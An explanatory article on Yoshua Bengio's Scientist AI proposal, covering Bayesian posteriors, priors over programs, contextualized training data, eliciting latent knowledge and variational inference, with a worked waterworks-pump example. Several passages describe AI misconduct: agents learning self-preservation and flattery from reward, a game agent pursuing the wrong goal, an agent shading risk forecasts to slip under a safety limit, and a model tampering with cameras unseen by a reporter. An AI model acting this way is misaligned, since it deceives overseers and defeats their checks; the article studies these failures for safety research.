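# Amortized Bayesian inference as the basis for non-agentic predictive AI

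## What a Bayesian predictor is and why it might lack goals

A Bayesian predictor is a system that answers a question with a probability, which it gets by using Bayes' rule to weigh competing explanations of a body of data. Statisticians routinely apply the rule to small problems. Since 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has argued for applying it on a far larger scale. He and his collaborators want to train a neural network to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would yield from a fixed collection of data, without giving the network goals. They call the design Scientist AI and the network at its centre the Predictor. Such a system could forecast the result of an experiment or the danger of an action, and people or other software would decide what to do with the forecast.

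The proposal joins some old mathematics to a newer and much more contested claim about agency. The mathematics fits into a small example.

### Three theories and one forecast

Suppose a pump at a waterworks has stopped and an engineer wants to know whether restarting it will burst a pipe. Three theories could explain the stoppage: a cracked casing (T1), a faulty sensor (T2) or a blocked outlet (T3). A theory here is any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to both the observed data and future events.

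Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the data. Let the priors be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post of February 2024, Bengio gave a rule that favors shorter theories. A theory that takes L bits to write down gets a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L. The priors above follow this rule if the engineer's shorthand for the three theories is 0, 10 and 11.

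Now the engineer reads the pump's log. The likelihood of a theory is the probability it assigns to this log: 0.1 for T1, 0.4 for T2 and 0.2 for T3. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products. Statisticians call that sum Z, or the partition function, and the resulting probabilities the posterior.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of a burst |
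|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, cracked casing | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| T2, faulty sensor | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| T3, blocked outlet | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 0.20 | 1 | |

The last column gives the probability of a burst on restart under each theory. To forecast a burst, the engineer averages that column using the posterior probabilities as weights: (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.25 × 0.6) = 0.475. This average is called the posterior predictive. Before the log came in, the same average weighted by the priors was 0.65. The log therefore lowered the forecast, but it is still well above 0.2, the probability of a burst under T2, the most likely theory.

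The safety case for Bayesian methods depends mostly on the gap between the averaged estimate of 0.475 and T2's estimate of 0.2. Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting the data, and a network that commits to one good explanation can fit as well as one that hedges among several. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training therefore normally produces overconfidence, which is dangerous when the network is forecasting harm. Under a rule that forbids any restart with more than a 40% chance of a burst, an engineer who trusts T2 could go ahead, while one who averages could not.

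Averaging accounts only for the theories on the list. If the real cause is some fourth fault, 0.475 is a correct calculation from the wrong set of theories, which statisticians call misspecification. An approximate method can also lose a theory that was on the list. Without T1, the posterior becomes 2/3 for T2 and 1/3 for T3, the forecast falls to 0.33, and the restart goes ahead. Bengio calls missing theories the really serious danger and worries much less about crediting a bad theory, since that would mostly make the system too cautious. This is right for the veto the post describes, which rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. But when forecasts are averaged, a bad theory can make the system less cautious. Adding a spurious T4 with an unnormalized weight of 0.05 and no chance of a burst lowers the forecast from 0.475 to 0.38, again below the limit.

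### Why nobody can finish the sum

Three theories fit in a table, but the theories Bengio has in mind are causal models or computer programs of any length. Computing Z exactly would require a term for every one of these theories. There are about 2 × 10^90 strings of just 300 bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and 300 bits hold fewer than forty characters of ordinary text.

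Even a single term in the sum over theories can be too hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. A theory of the weather may state directly how likely the grass is to be wet when it rains. But calculating the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over every combination of the other possible causes, such as snow, sleet and a neighbour's sprinkler. If the question leaves fifty yes-or-no facts unspecified, there are about 10^15 combinations. Computing the likelihood of a large theory usually requires a similar sum, nested within the sum over theories.

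Comparing two theories is much easier. T2 has an unnormalized weight of 0.10 and T1 has 0.05, so T2 is twice as probable whatever the value of Z. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard family of sampling methods, uses such ratios. It moves from theory to theory, accepting or rejecting each step by comparing weights, and in the long run visits every theory in proportion to its posterior probability. This can take a very long time when good theories are far apart with only bad ones between them. The work also starts from scratch with each new dataset, as *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on models of human reaction times, points out.

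Amortized inference does computation in advance so that later queries can be answered quickly. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described algorithms that do this for a wide range of queries. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) applied the idea to human reasoning. Gershman and Goodman noted that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so they repeat the same work when given the same question twice. People seem to reuse earlier work. In one experiment, 146 online participants looked at a chain of command whose officers an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer would defect with probability 0.7 if the superior had defected, and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. Participants judged the chances that particular officers would defect, and one hard question contained an easier question as a step. When the easier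 question came first, participants' answers to it correlated with their answers to the hard one (a correlation of 0.28). When it came afterwards, the correlation disappeared. In a second, timed experiment, participants who had already seen the easier question answered the hard one faster.

The effects are modest, but they show that reusing an earlier answer saves time and also carries its errors into the later one. Gershman and Goodman add that storing inferences uses resources, so a reasoner has to choose which ones are worth keeping.

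Neural networks involve the same trade-off on a larger scale. Researchers simulate many datasets from known causes and train a network to go from data to posterior. A single pass through the network then replaces the long calculation. According to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide for scientists, such a network can draw posterior samples in milliseconds. In work on planetary atmospheres, *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025) reports that training took roughly as much computation as one run of the usual method, so the network saves computation after very few uses. Because each pass is fast, researchers can also run the network on thousands of simulated cases to check whether its stated probabilities are accurate.

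Amortization makes a network less general. A network trained on an experiment with three conditions cannot take data from one with four or five, because, as *Divide-and-Conquer* explains, its inputs and outputs have the wrong shape. Scientist AI would need an unusual kind of generality. Its Predictor would have to answer any question that someone can put into words, using one fixed body of data, whereas the astronomers ask the same question about changing data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on specialized theories, short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to generate.

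### The case against imitation and reward

Bengio prefers a predictor to an assistant that gets things done because of how companies train assistants. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio's post of 11 September 2026, describes two stages of that training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate human text. People with goals wrote that text, so the patterns the model learns include goals such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model by trial and error towards behaviour that earns reward, such as giving right answers, finishing tasks and winning raters' approval. Approval is a vague target, because flattery can earn it as well as truth. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any target, so a system that is good at finding ways to earn reward may start doing both, even if nobody asked it to.

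Experiments support some of this. The 2025 paper describes a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. It had learned a different goal even though the reward was correct. That case involves reward alone, whereas large language models go through both stages, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributes. Bengio offers the September account as a set of hypotheses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the supposed common cause "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's outputs.

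The remedy has gone through several versions. Bengio's *AI Scientists* (May 2023) outlined two networks. One, the "AI Scientist", would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, like a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. The other would learn from it to answer questions. The February 2024 post added the argument about missing theories. Later that year, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* turned to calculating limits on risk, but conceded that a complete theory of the world would generally be too large for the calculation. The long paper of February 2025 combined these ideas into a research plan. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to carry out the plan, and by October was presenting it in a talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (2025). The formal argument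 followed in a paper dated 14 July 2026. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said, "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". By late November 2026 no one had published a Predictor built to the full design.

### What would make it an agent

Whether the remedy works depends on what an agent is. Bengio and colleagues define agency by three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which determine its power to change the world; a brilliant person with locked-in syndrome has almost none. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means having preferences about the environment, which the paper describes more exactly as breaking "an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another. The paper claims that a system needs all three to pose the kind of danger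 people fear from rogue AI. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to outputting probabilities, and is meant to have no goal-directedness.

The paper illustrates the last pillar by contrasting a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained with log likelihood, which has no preference. The way training scores the classifier's forecasts shows why this description might fit. A forecast q scores log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. If the true probability is p, the forecast with the best expected score is q = p, regardless of what the event is or who wants it to happen. Doubling the score for when the event happens changes the best forecast to 2p/(1 + p), which raises the engineer's 0.475 to 0.64. Bengio and colleagues count a classifier with such an uneven score as having a preference. This is a broad definition, since most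 people would call the effect a bias when nothing in the classifier works towards a burst pipe.

A Predictor with no preferences could still have learned a great deal about agents. If a language model continues a fraudster's letter to a bank, it produces the lie. A Predictor asked "Will the letter contain a false statement?" answers truthfully by returning 0.95. The 2026 paper builds on this difference between forecasting what an agent will do and choosing outputs to bring something about. To keep the two separate, the design marks its training data to distinguish "someone claimed x" from x, and it bars training from favouring a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call the result disinterested, because it has no preference about what follows from its answers, and honest, in the sense that only the prior, the class of models and the data determine those answers.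 A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, but it does not choose its answers strategically.

The scaffold would take any actions. It is ordinary code that receives a goal, draws up plans and queries the Predictor about them. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on wider safety engineering, gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch and uses the Predictor to assess whether the patch is safe. Because the goals are in the scaffold, an auditor can read them.

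### Predictions or moves

There is an obvious objection to the chess example. By the paper's account, a classifier trained to grade chess moves by quality has no goals. But if someone always plays the move it grades highest, the person and the classifier together form a chess player, and a strong one if the grades are good. The network's weights haven't changed, but its outputs are now called moves instead of classifications. A language model can likewise be described as only predicting the next word. If a system can always be described as only predicting, that description cannot be what makes it safe.

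Bengio's own terminology gives the retort some support. The 2023 post called the question-answering network an "AI Agent" because one can ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. The 2025 paper describes a network with the same job, computing the posterior predictive, as non-agentic. The paper also acknowledges that a question-answering machine may count as an agent that acts on the world through its users, and that anyone could build a more ordinary agent by repeatedly asking the machine for the next action and feeding back the results.

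There is a good answer, which turns on how a system arrives at its outputs. What makes a capable agent worrying is that its outputs are fitted to an outcome, so that they shift when people try to prevent that outcome. Suppose the waterworks forbids restarts above 40%. An agent that wants the pump running has a reason to report 0.39. If the limit moves to 30%, it has a reason to report 0.29. A disinterested predictor reports 0.475 in both cases, because the limit is no evidence about the casing, the sensor or the outlet. That is a real difference between two systems, and no relabelling removes it. (Forecasts that help to make themselves true complicate the picture, since the use of the answer then does bear on what the right answer is.)

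Even if the Predictor has no goals of its own, a question can introduce one. If someone asks which program would make a robot finish a job fastest, then installs the program without reading it, a truthful answer can still push the world strongly in one direction. The 2026 paper's guarantees therefore cover goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that others build around it.

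According to the 2025 paper, Scientist AI has no situational awareness, meaning no grasp of its own place in the world. But a system that forms theories about everything in its data will probably form some about systems like itself. The 2026 version depends less on this lack of awareness. It allows the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers, and relies on training that never rewarded any of those effects.

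The training method therefore matters, and methods differ by degree in how strongly they encourage agency. If a system learned from a company's share price over years of continuous action, it is hard to imagine it succeeding without becoming a powerful agent. Training current language models with rewards for shorter tasks encourages agency less, and training a network only to match a fixed set of probabilities encourages it very little. For a given amount of computing power, such a network is very probably less agentic. But developers usually aim for a level of ability, and if goal-seeking is an efficient way to reach it, a predictor may need far more computation to get there. The extra computation could bring back some of the agency that the training method was meant to avoid. Which effect is larger probably depends on the ability in question, and it may take experiments to find out.

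## Choosing the hypotheses, the prior and the data

A network that learns only to match a set of probabilities can be no better than those probabilities, so its builder has to define them before training starts. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define them using true-or-false statements, causal models written as programs, a prior over those programs, and a dataset that separates facts from claims.

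### Statements and causal models

The basic unit is a statement that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" does not qualify, and neither does "Red is the best color", which expresses a taste. Attributing either one to a speaker makes it a valid statement, since the person either did or did not say it. Each valid statement gets a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Users can combine statements with "and" and "not", and can query the probability that a statement y is true given that another statement x is true.

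In ordinary statistics, a modeller defines a few variables and supplies examples of each. Here, only the wording of a statement defines its variable, and most of the variables will never appear in the data. The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) relies on the way language combines familiar parts into new meanings. A network trained on other sentences about pumps, casings and cracks should be able to interpret "the casing of pump 3 is cracked".

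A theory here is a causal model. It gives every variable a rule that determines its value from a finite set of other variables, called its parents, plus some random noise. For example, "Pump 3 stopped on Tuesday" might have "the casing is cracked" and "the sensor is faulty" as parents, with the noise representing everything else. Because infinitely many rules can't be written out, a causal model is treated as a program that takes the name of a variable and returns its rule. Causes must not come later than their effects, and the Predictor's own released answers must not be causes of the data it learned from. Each future variable must also share its rule with some past variable, so that last year's stoppages can help predict next week's.

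The target is then the posterior predictive from the pump example, P(y | x, D), with programs in place of the three faults and D as the fixed dataset. More computation brings the network's output closer to this probability, but only a different dataset or prior can change the probability.

### How much the prior decides

The only formal requirements on the prior are that every causal model has a probability above zero and that the noise variables are independent. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be "broad and epistemically neutral", and give the example of one that favours short descriptions, like the 2 to the power −L rule in Bengio's blog post. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, because the probabilities of infinitely many programs must sum to 1, so almost all of the long programs must have very low probability.

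A hypothesis's length depends on the language used to describe it. In the engineer's shorthand, the cracked casing was 0 and the faulty sensor was 10. A technician who mostly deals with sensors might well have swapped the two codes. The priors for T1 and T2 would then be 1/4 and 1/2, and the same log would give a burst forecast of 0.34 instead of 0.475. The change of codes alone would bring the forecast below the 40% limit, and the restart would go ahead.

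More evidence shrinks the difference between the two forecasts. With a second independent log that has the same likelihoods as the first, they become 0.34 and 0.26. After five such logs, both are 0.21.

A standard theorem about general-purpose programming languages limits the disagreement. A program written in one language can run in another with a translator in front of it, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of the translator. If the translator is c bits long, the priors differ by a factor of at most about 2^c. This is reassuring for questions with a lot of relevant data. But a translator of only 100 bits allows a factor of about 10^30. A guardrail, the rule that withholds an answer or action when the predicted added risk is too high, will often face hazards that have rarely or never happened, and for those the choice of language could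 largely determine the answer.

The 2026 paper does not choose a single language for its causal models, which may use natural language, mathematics and computer code. Natural language, at least, is far from neutral, because it has short words for whatever people talk about most. This bias may be an advantage if it leads to theories people can read, but using natural language is still a choice. The paper acknowledges that its formal notion of neutrality holds only to the extent that the prior is even. It also sets aside the case in which someone deliberately engineers the prior or the dataset so that an honest posterior leads to harm.

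### A correct model and enough data

The accuracy argument requires at least one correct causal model in the class. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true probability distribution. That distribution covers both the facts themselves and which facts end up in the dataset. For example, newspapers report the pump that burst but not the thousands that restarted without bursting, so a model that doesn't account for this selection will overestimate how often pumps burst.

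Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Every known scientific theory would then fit in the class. This is a decent argument that a correct program exists, but not that the program is short. If the shortest correct description of the world is a billion bits long, its prior is 2 to the power of minus a billion, and the data must make up for that low prior before the description can overtake simpler theories that are slightly wrong. A network of realistic size could not represent such a description anyway. In practice the Predictor will average over approximations, and the effect on its calibration must be determined by testing.

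The other assumption is that the data are informative. As the dataset grows, what can be learned from it about the right causal model must approach what could be learned from all observable facts together. Even all those facts would leave some questions open. For example, a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds makes the same predictions as a model that runs the other way, so no data can distinguish them. People's intentions and beliefs also count as unobservable, so the Predictor can only infer them. The assumption concerns a limit that no actual dataset reaches. The authors say that their theorems do not settle the separate question of whether a finite dataset contains enough information to assess the relevant hazards.

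### Turning text into records

Most recorded knowledge is in text, and most text consists of people asserting things, sometimes wrongly. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), starts from the observation that even when a statement is false, it is true that someone made it. Ptolemy, for example, did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although it does not. Contextualization rewrites the training data on this principle.

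The 2026 paper illustrates it with a Flat Earth Society FAQ page, which contains the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualizing software first has to isolate the claim and work out what it means, which can be hard. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) proved an upper limit on how often any system can recover a speaker's meaning from an utterance alone. They use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" when he wants someone to bring him one. The limit is lower when more of the meaning lies in the situation, and no amount of extra text raises it. Recording the source and date restores some of the situation, though it may not reveal whether a writer was joking.

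The software then writes direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements in a special factual syntax. It records every other claim as a communication act, with its source, venue and date. The Flat Earth claim is false, but the dataset records only that it appeared in the Society's FAQ in 2025, which is true.

The claim itself becomes a latent variable, which no record contains and the Predictor has to infer. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record. When a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals, and it can add others, such as the Society's wish to explain falling objects without gravity. The Predictor gives each proposal a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well they account for the data. The claim that a flat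 Earth is accelerating upward conflicts with nearly all the other data, so its probability should end up negligible.

Bayes' rule takes a source's reliability into account. A report of X multiplies the odds on X by the probability that the source would say X if X were true, divided by the probability that it would say X if X were false. If the Society would print its claim either way, the ratio is 1 and the record does not change the odds. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They argue that a language model trained on this text would come to repeat the sentence, whereas a contextualized model would only learn more about the people who write it.

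Changing the syntax is not enough to reach that conclusion. Suppose the Predictor gives each page a likelihood ratio of 1.1, where 1 would mean no evidence, and treats 1,000 copied pages as independent evidence. The odds on a flat Earth then rise by a factor of 1.1 to the power 1,000, or about 10^41. To avoid this error, the Predictor has to learn from the data that the pages share a common cause. A single reliability score per source would not be enough either. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how language models weigh testimony, discusses earlier findings that models have systematic preferences among named sources and that credibility varies with the claim as well as the source.

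The boundary of the factual category is also less clear than the rule suggests. In his talk, Bengio classes even the claims in a scientific paper as communication acts. Yet the 2026 paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of factual syntax, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* does the same with "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both statements are true, but neither is a direct measurement or a proof. Someone has to decide when a scientific conclusion is settled enough to enter as a fact. If a false statement is entered this way, no later evidence can lower its probability, because Bayes' rule takes the dataset as given. The 2026 paper says such errors will probably be rare, and recommends data-quality checks and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

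The paper states requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. In November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no implementation. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, still offered the subject as a project in its call for the Winter 2027 cohort. According to MATS's *LawZero* page, the mentors want to test whether contextualization reduces bias when the data come from unreliable agents. So nobody has yet shown publicly that contextualization works at scale.

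*Epistemic Goggles* (2026), which comes from outside LawZero, is slightly encouraging on one part of the problem. It describes a module that edits a model's training updates so that the model learns a text's status along with its content. In one test, every question touched on a planted claim, and 79% of the answers that resisted the claim mentioned its origin. The figure was 10% on a more mixed set of questions, and on neutral questions the model never mentioned the origin. A network can apparently store where a claim came from and use that information selectively. However, the experiment planted particular claims, while contextualization would have to sort an entire training corpus.

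### Does compression favour the truth?

Direct measurements and proofs are scarce outside science and mathematics, so for most subjects the Predictor must learn about facts through latents. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, factual latents will play a central part in the best causal models because they compress the data. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact helps explain warnings on labels, hospital reports and laboratory results in many languages. A model without it must explain each of these separately, which takes a longer description. Bengio and colleagues have not proved this assumption and describe it as a premise to test.

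In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the models gave to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

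With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared at every size, with scores between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the wrong answers being slightly shorter. In larger models, of up to 3 billion parameters, he varied how he chose the wrong answer to each problem in the training data. When the models could learn the pattern in these choices, the score fell from 55% to 43%. The correct answer did keep a small lead over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication. Two further experiments failed to show that compression caused the preference for the truth.

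These models had no source labels, measurements or explicit latents, so they do not test Scientist AI. Still, the pattern is discouraging for the compression argument alone, because many important errors belong to systems with rules, such as astrology and much obsolete medicine. Contextualized data can count against such systems when their claims conflict with measurements. Where few measurements exist, a consistent false system may compress the record about as well as the truth.

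### Truth or informed opinion

A latent can compress the data well and still have the wrong meaning. People write X mostly because they believe it, and they often believe it because well-informed people do. A latent meaning "informed people would say X" can therefore explain the written record as well as the truth of X does, or better. For example, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid for much of the twentieth century. Expert opinion predicts what they wrote in textbooks, while the presence of the bacterium that causes many ulcers predicts what a biopsy would find. A good model of the world needs both latents, but the Predictor may use the wrong one when someone asks whether X is true.

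This is a version of a problem from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021). The paper imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the footage doesn't reveal it. One could train a "reporter" to read the model's internal state and answer questions, using cases where people know the answers. But two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the model's internal state represents, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match when that person would be right, but differ when tampering makes the footage misleading.

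Training may even favour the simulator, which can be the simpler and faster of the two. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the model's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the situations compatible with the footage. Its answers would then depend on the state but still reveal nothing about the tampering.

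Bengio and colleagues reply that, in their design, at least part of the Predictor's reasoning uses no private code that would need translating. The Explainer has to put its latents into words, the Predictor has to assign them probabilities, and those probabilities feed into the final answer. Because the same words name a latent, the content of a claim and sometimes a measured fact, a single shared meaning should compress the data best. A deviant meaning would need a longer description and would have to explain the data better to make up for the added length.

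The extra description may be short, though, because the Predictor already needs a detailed model of informed people to predict what they write, and referring to that model adds little. Labelling mistakes could then be enough to favour "informed people would say so" over "true" as the meaning of a latent. If the software puts 1,000 statements into factual syntax and three of them are errors that most experts share, a latent that means "true" conflicts with the evidence on those three, whereas one that means "informed people would say so" fits all 1,000.

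Bengio claims a more limited guarantee in the talk. With enough data and computation, the system might not report everything it knows, but people could trust whatever it asserted with high confidence. That could be enough for a cautious guardrail, which can treat "unknown" as a reason to stop. But the guarantee holds only if "true" has kept its meaning. If it has come to mean informed opinion, the system will confidently repeat the experts' mistakes. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning and said he could not completely rule it out. He suggested checking the latents against the way a normal language model understands the same words. That would catch strange meanings, but a model trained on human text is poorly suited to distinguishing what is true from what people say.

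The 2026 paper proposes better tests, including rewording and translating queries, looking for contradictions, and using factual syntax on subjects where the training data contain mostly claims. Informed opinion is usually consistent across paraphrases, so the last test seems the most useful. For example, an assessor could end the training data in 1980 and ask about medical beliefs that later measurements overturned. A Predictor would fail if it was confident in the old consensus despite contrary measurements in its data.

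The authors concede that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in words, and an optimizer hidden in its weights could give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that their safety guarantee still holds, because dangerous distortions would have to be coordinated and would therefore be rare. The guarantee then depends on the argument about what training is likely to produce.

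### Contested moral claims

Contextualization turns "torture is wrong" into a record that a particular person said it. Bengio and colleagues present this as neutral between philosophers who think moral claims can be true and those who think they express attitudes, since both agree that the person said it. They don't guarantee that the Predictor will converge on moral truth, and they claim accuracy only for statements with definite truth values.

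The records are neutral about whether a sentence like "torture is wrong" is a claim or an attitude, but the latent variables are not. If it is a claim, the Explainer must include its truth as a possible cause of people's saying it. If it is an attitude, like a preference for red, there is no such variable. The software must either include the variable or omit it, so it assumes an answer to the dispute.

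Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by asking about consequences they have described themselves. People still have to choose the moral principle, but as LawZero points out, the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate it without having the goal of upholding it. If the principle is vague, the posterior can spread its probability over several readings, and a cautious rule can take the more alarming ones into account.

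## Training a network to output the posterior directly

Once a builder has fixed the theories, the prior and the data, the posterior is determined but still has to be computed. Two established methods train a network to approximate it. Variational inference starts from the actual data and searches for the distribution over theories that best fits them. Simulation starts from the prior, generates many datasets with known causes, and trains a network to infer the causes from the data. The pump example is small enough to work through both methods by hand.

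### A lower bound on the evidence

Variational inference replaces the sum over theories with an optimization. The builder chooses a family of distributions that are easy to handle and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Call a candidate q, so that q(T) is the probability it gives to theory T. Let w(T) be the theory's prior times its likelihood, which was 0.05 for T1, 0.10 for T2 and 0.05 for T3. Bayes' rule says that w(T) = p(T | D) × Z, where p(T | D) is the posterior. For any theory, then,

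log Z = log [w(T) / q(T)] + log [q(T) / p(T | D)].

The left side is the same for every theory, so averaging over theories with q as the weights leaves it unchanged. The average of the last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the posterior. It measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The average of the other term on the right therefore cannot exceed log Z. Statisticians also call Z the evidence, so they call this average the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

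The ELBO contains neither Z nor the posterior, so a computer can estimate it by drawing theories from q and calculating their weights. Since log Z is fixed, any change to q that raises the ELBO reduces the divergence by the same amount.

Suppose the engineer allows only distributions that put all their probability on one theory. T2 then scores log 0.1, while T1 and T3 each score log 0.05, so the method picks T2. This is the best distribution in the family, but the engineer is again trusting T2 alone. The true log evidence is log 0.2, so the gap is log 2, or about 0.69. Calculating the divergence directly gives the same answer, because q gives T2 a probability of 1 and the posterior gives it 0.5. If q is the exact posterior, w(T)/q(T) is 0.2 for all three theories and the gap is zero.

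### Dropping theories or blurring them

KL divergence depends on which distribution supplies the weights for the average. The ELBO uses the reverse KL, which takes its weights from q. A theory to which q gives no probability adds nothing to this average, however probable it is under the posterior. Leaving it out raises the divergence only because its probability must go to the remaining theories. Putting probability on a theory that the posterior almost rules out raises the divergence far more.

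The forward KL is the posterior-weighted average of log [p(T | D) / q(T)]. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to any theory with positive posterior probability. In the pump example, it would be infinite for every distribution that puts all its probability on a single theory.

The two versions also behave differently when theories vary continuously. Suppose the posterior for some quantity has two equal peaks, at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the family contains only single bell curves. The best curve by reverse KL fits one peak and ignores the other, again with a gap of about log 2. Statisticians call this mode dropping, since a peak is a mode. The best curve by forward KL matches the mean and variance of the whole posterior, so its centre is at 0 and its standard deviation is about 3.2. It covers both peaks but gives the highest probability density to values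 near 0, which the posterior nearly excludes. When any plausible theory can trigger a veto, the forward KL failure is usually safer.

If the family contains the exact posterior, both divergences are zero at the posterior, so a perfect optimizer would not drop any theories. In practice, reverse KL training usually samples theories from q itself, so it never evaluates the weight of a theory that q no longer produces. Builders accept this because the forward KL requires samples from the posterior, which they don't have.

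A standard check can also miss mode dropping. One can estimate Z by drawing theories from q and averaging w(T)/q(T), and if the ratios vary little, the estimate looks reliable. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, repeat an older warning that low variation can mislead when q has missed an important mode. In the pump example, every draw is T2 and gives exactly 0.10, so the ratios don't vary at all, even though the estimate is half the true value.

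### The cost of sharing one network

So far q has been fitted to a single dataset. An amortized version trains one network to produce a q for any dataset, which adds a second source of error. The first is the approximation gap, the divergence between the posterior and the best q in the family. The second is the amortization gap, the additional divergence that results because the network's q is not the best one for the given dataset.

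Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, which pair two networks. A generator turns a list of latent numbers into an image, and an encoder takes an image and outputs an approximate posterior over the numbers. To separate the gaps, they optimized q afresh for each image and compared the result with the encoder's output. They estimated the true log evidence with much slower sampling methods. The table gives the gaps in nats, the units of natural logarithms. The pump's gap was 0.69 nats. The simple family treats the latent numbers as independent bell curves, and the flexible family allows more complicated shapes.

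| Images | Simple: approximation | Simple: amortization | Flexible: approximation | Flexible: amortization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible family removed most of the approximation gap, but the total gap fell only from 52.2 to 43.7 nats because most of the error came from sharing the encoder. These are small image models, so the figures will not carry over to a Predictor, but the trend is still a concern because amortization became the larger problem as the data became harder.

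A larger encoder narrowed the amortization gap on the training images, from 4.22 to 3.09 nats for clothing images with the simple family. But larger encoders also overfitted and did worse on new images. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes another remedy, which is to refine the network's answer for each case. This is slower than amortization alone, but it might be worth doing for a few dangerous decisions.

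The generators had also adapted to the encoders. The ELBO equals the log evidence minus the gap, so training can raise it either by explaining the data better or by making the posterior easier to approximate. Cremer and colleagues found that generators trained with the simple family had true posteriors closer to simple bell curves. If a builder trained causal models and inference together, training could favor a model partly because its hidden causes were easy to infer, a preference that would come from neither the prior nor the data.

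### Learning from simulated datasets

The second route uses simulation instead of calculating weights. A computer simulates 10,000 stoppages, each time drawing a fault according to the priors and then a log according to the fault. About 5,000 of the pumps have cracked casings, and 500 of these produce the engineer's exact log. Of the 2,500 with faulty sensors, 1,000 produce it, as do 500 of the 2,500 with blocked outlets. Among the 2,000 matching cases, 25% are cracked casings, 50% are faulty sensors and 25% are blocked outlets, which is the posterior. This method does not require calculating Z, which equals the share of simulations that match, 0.2.

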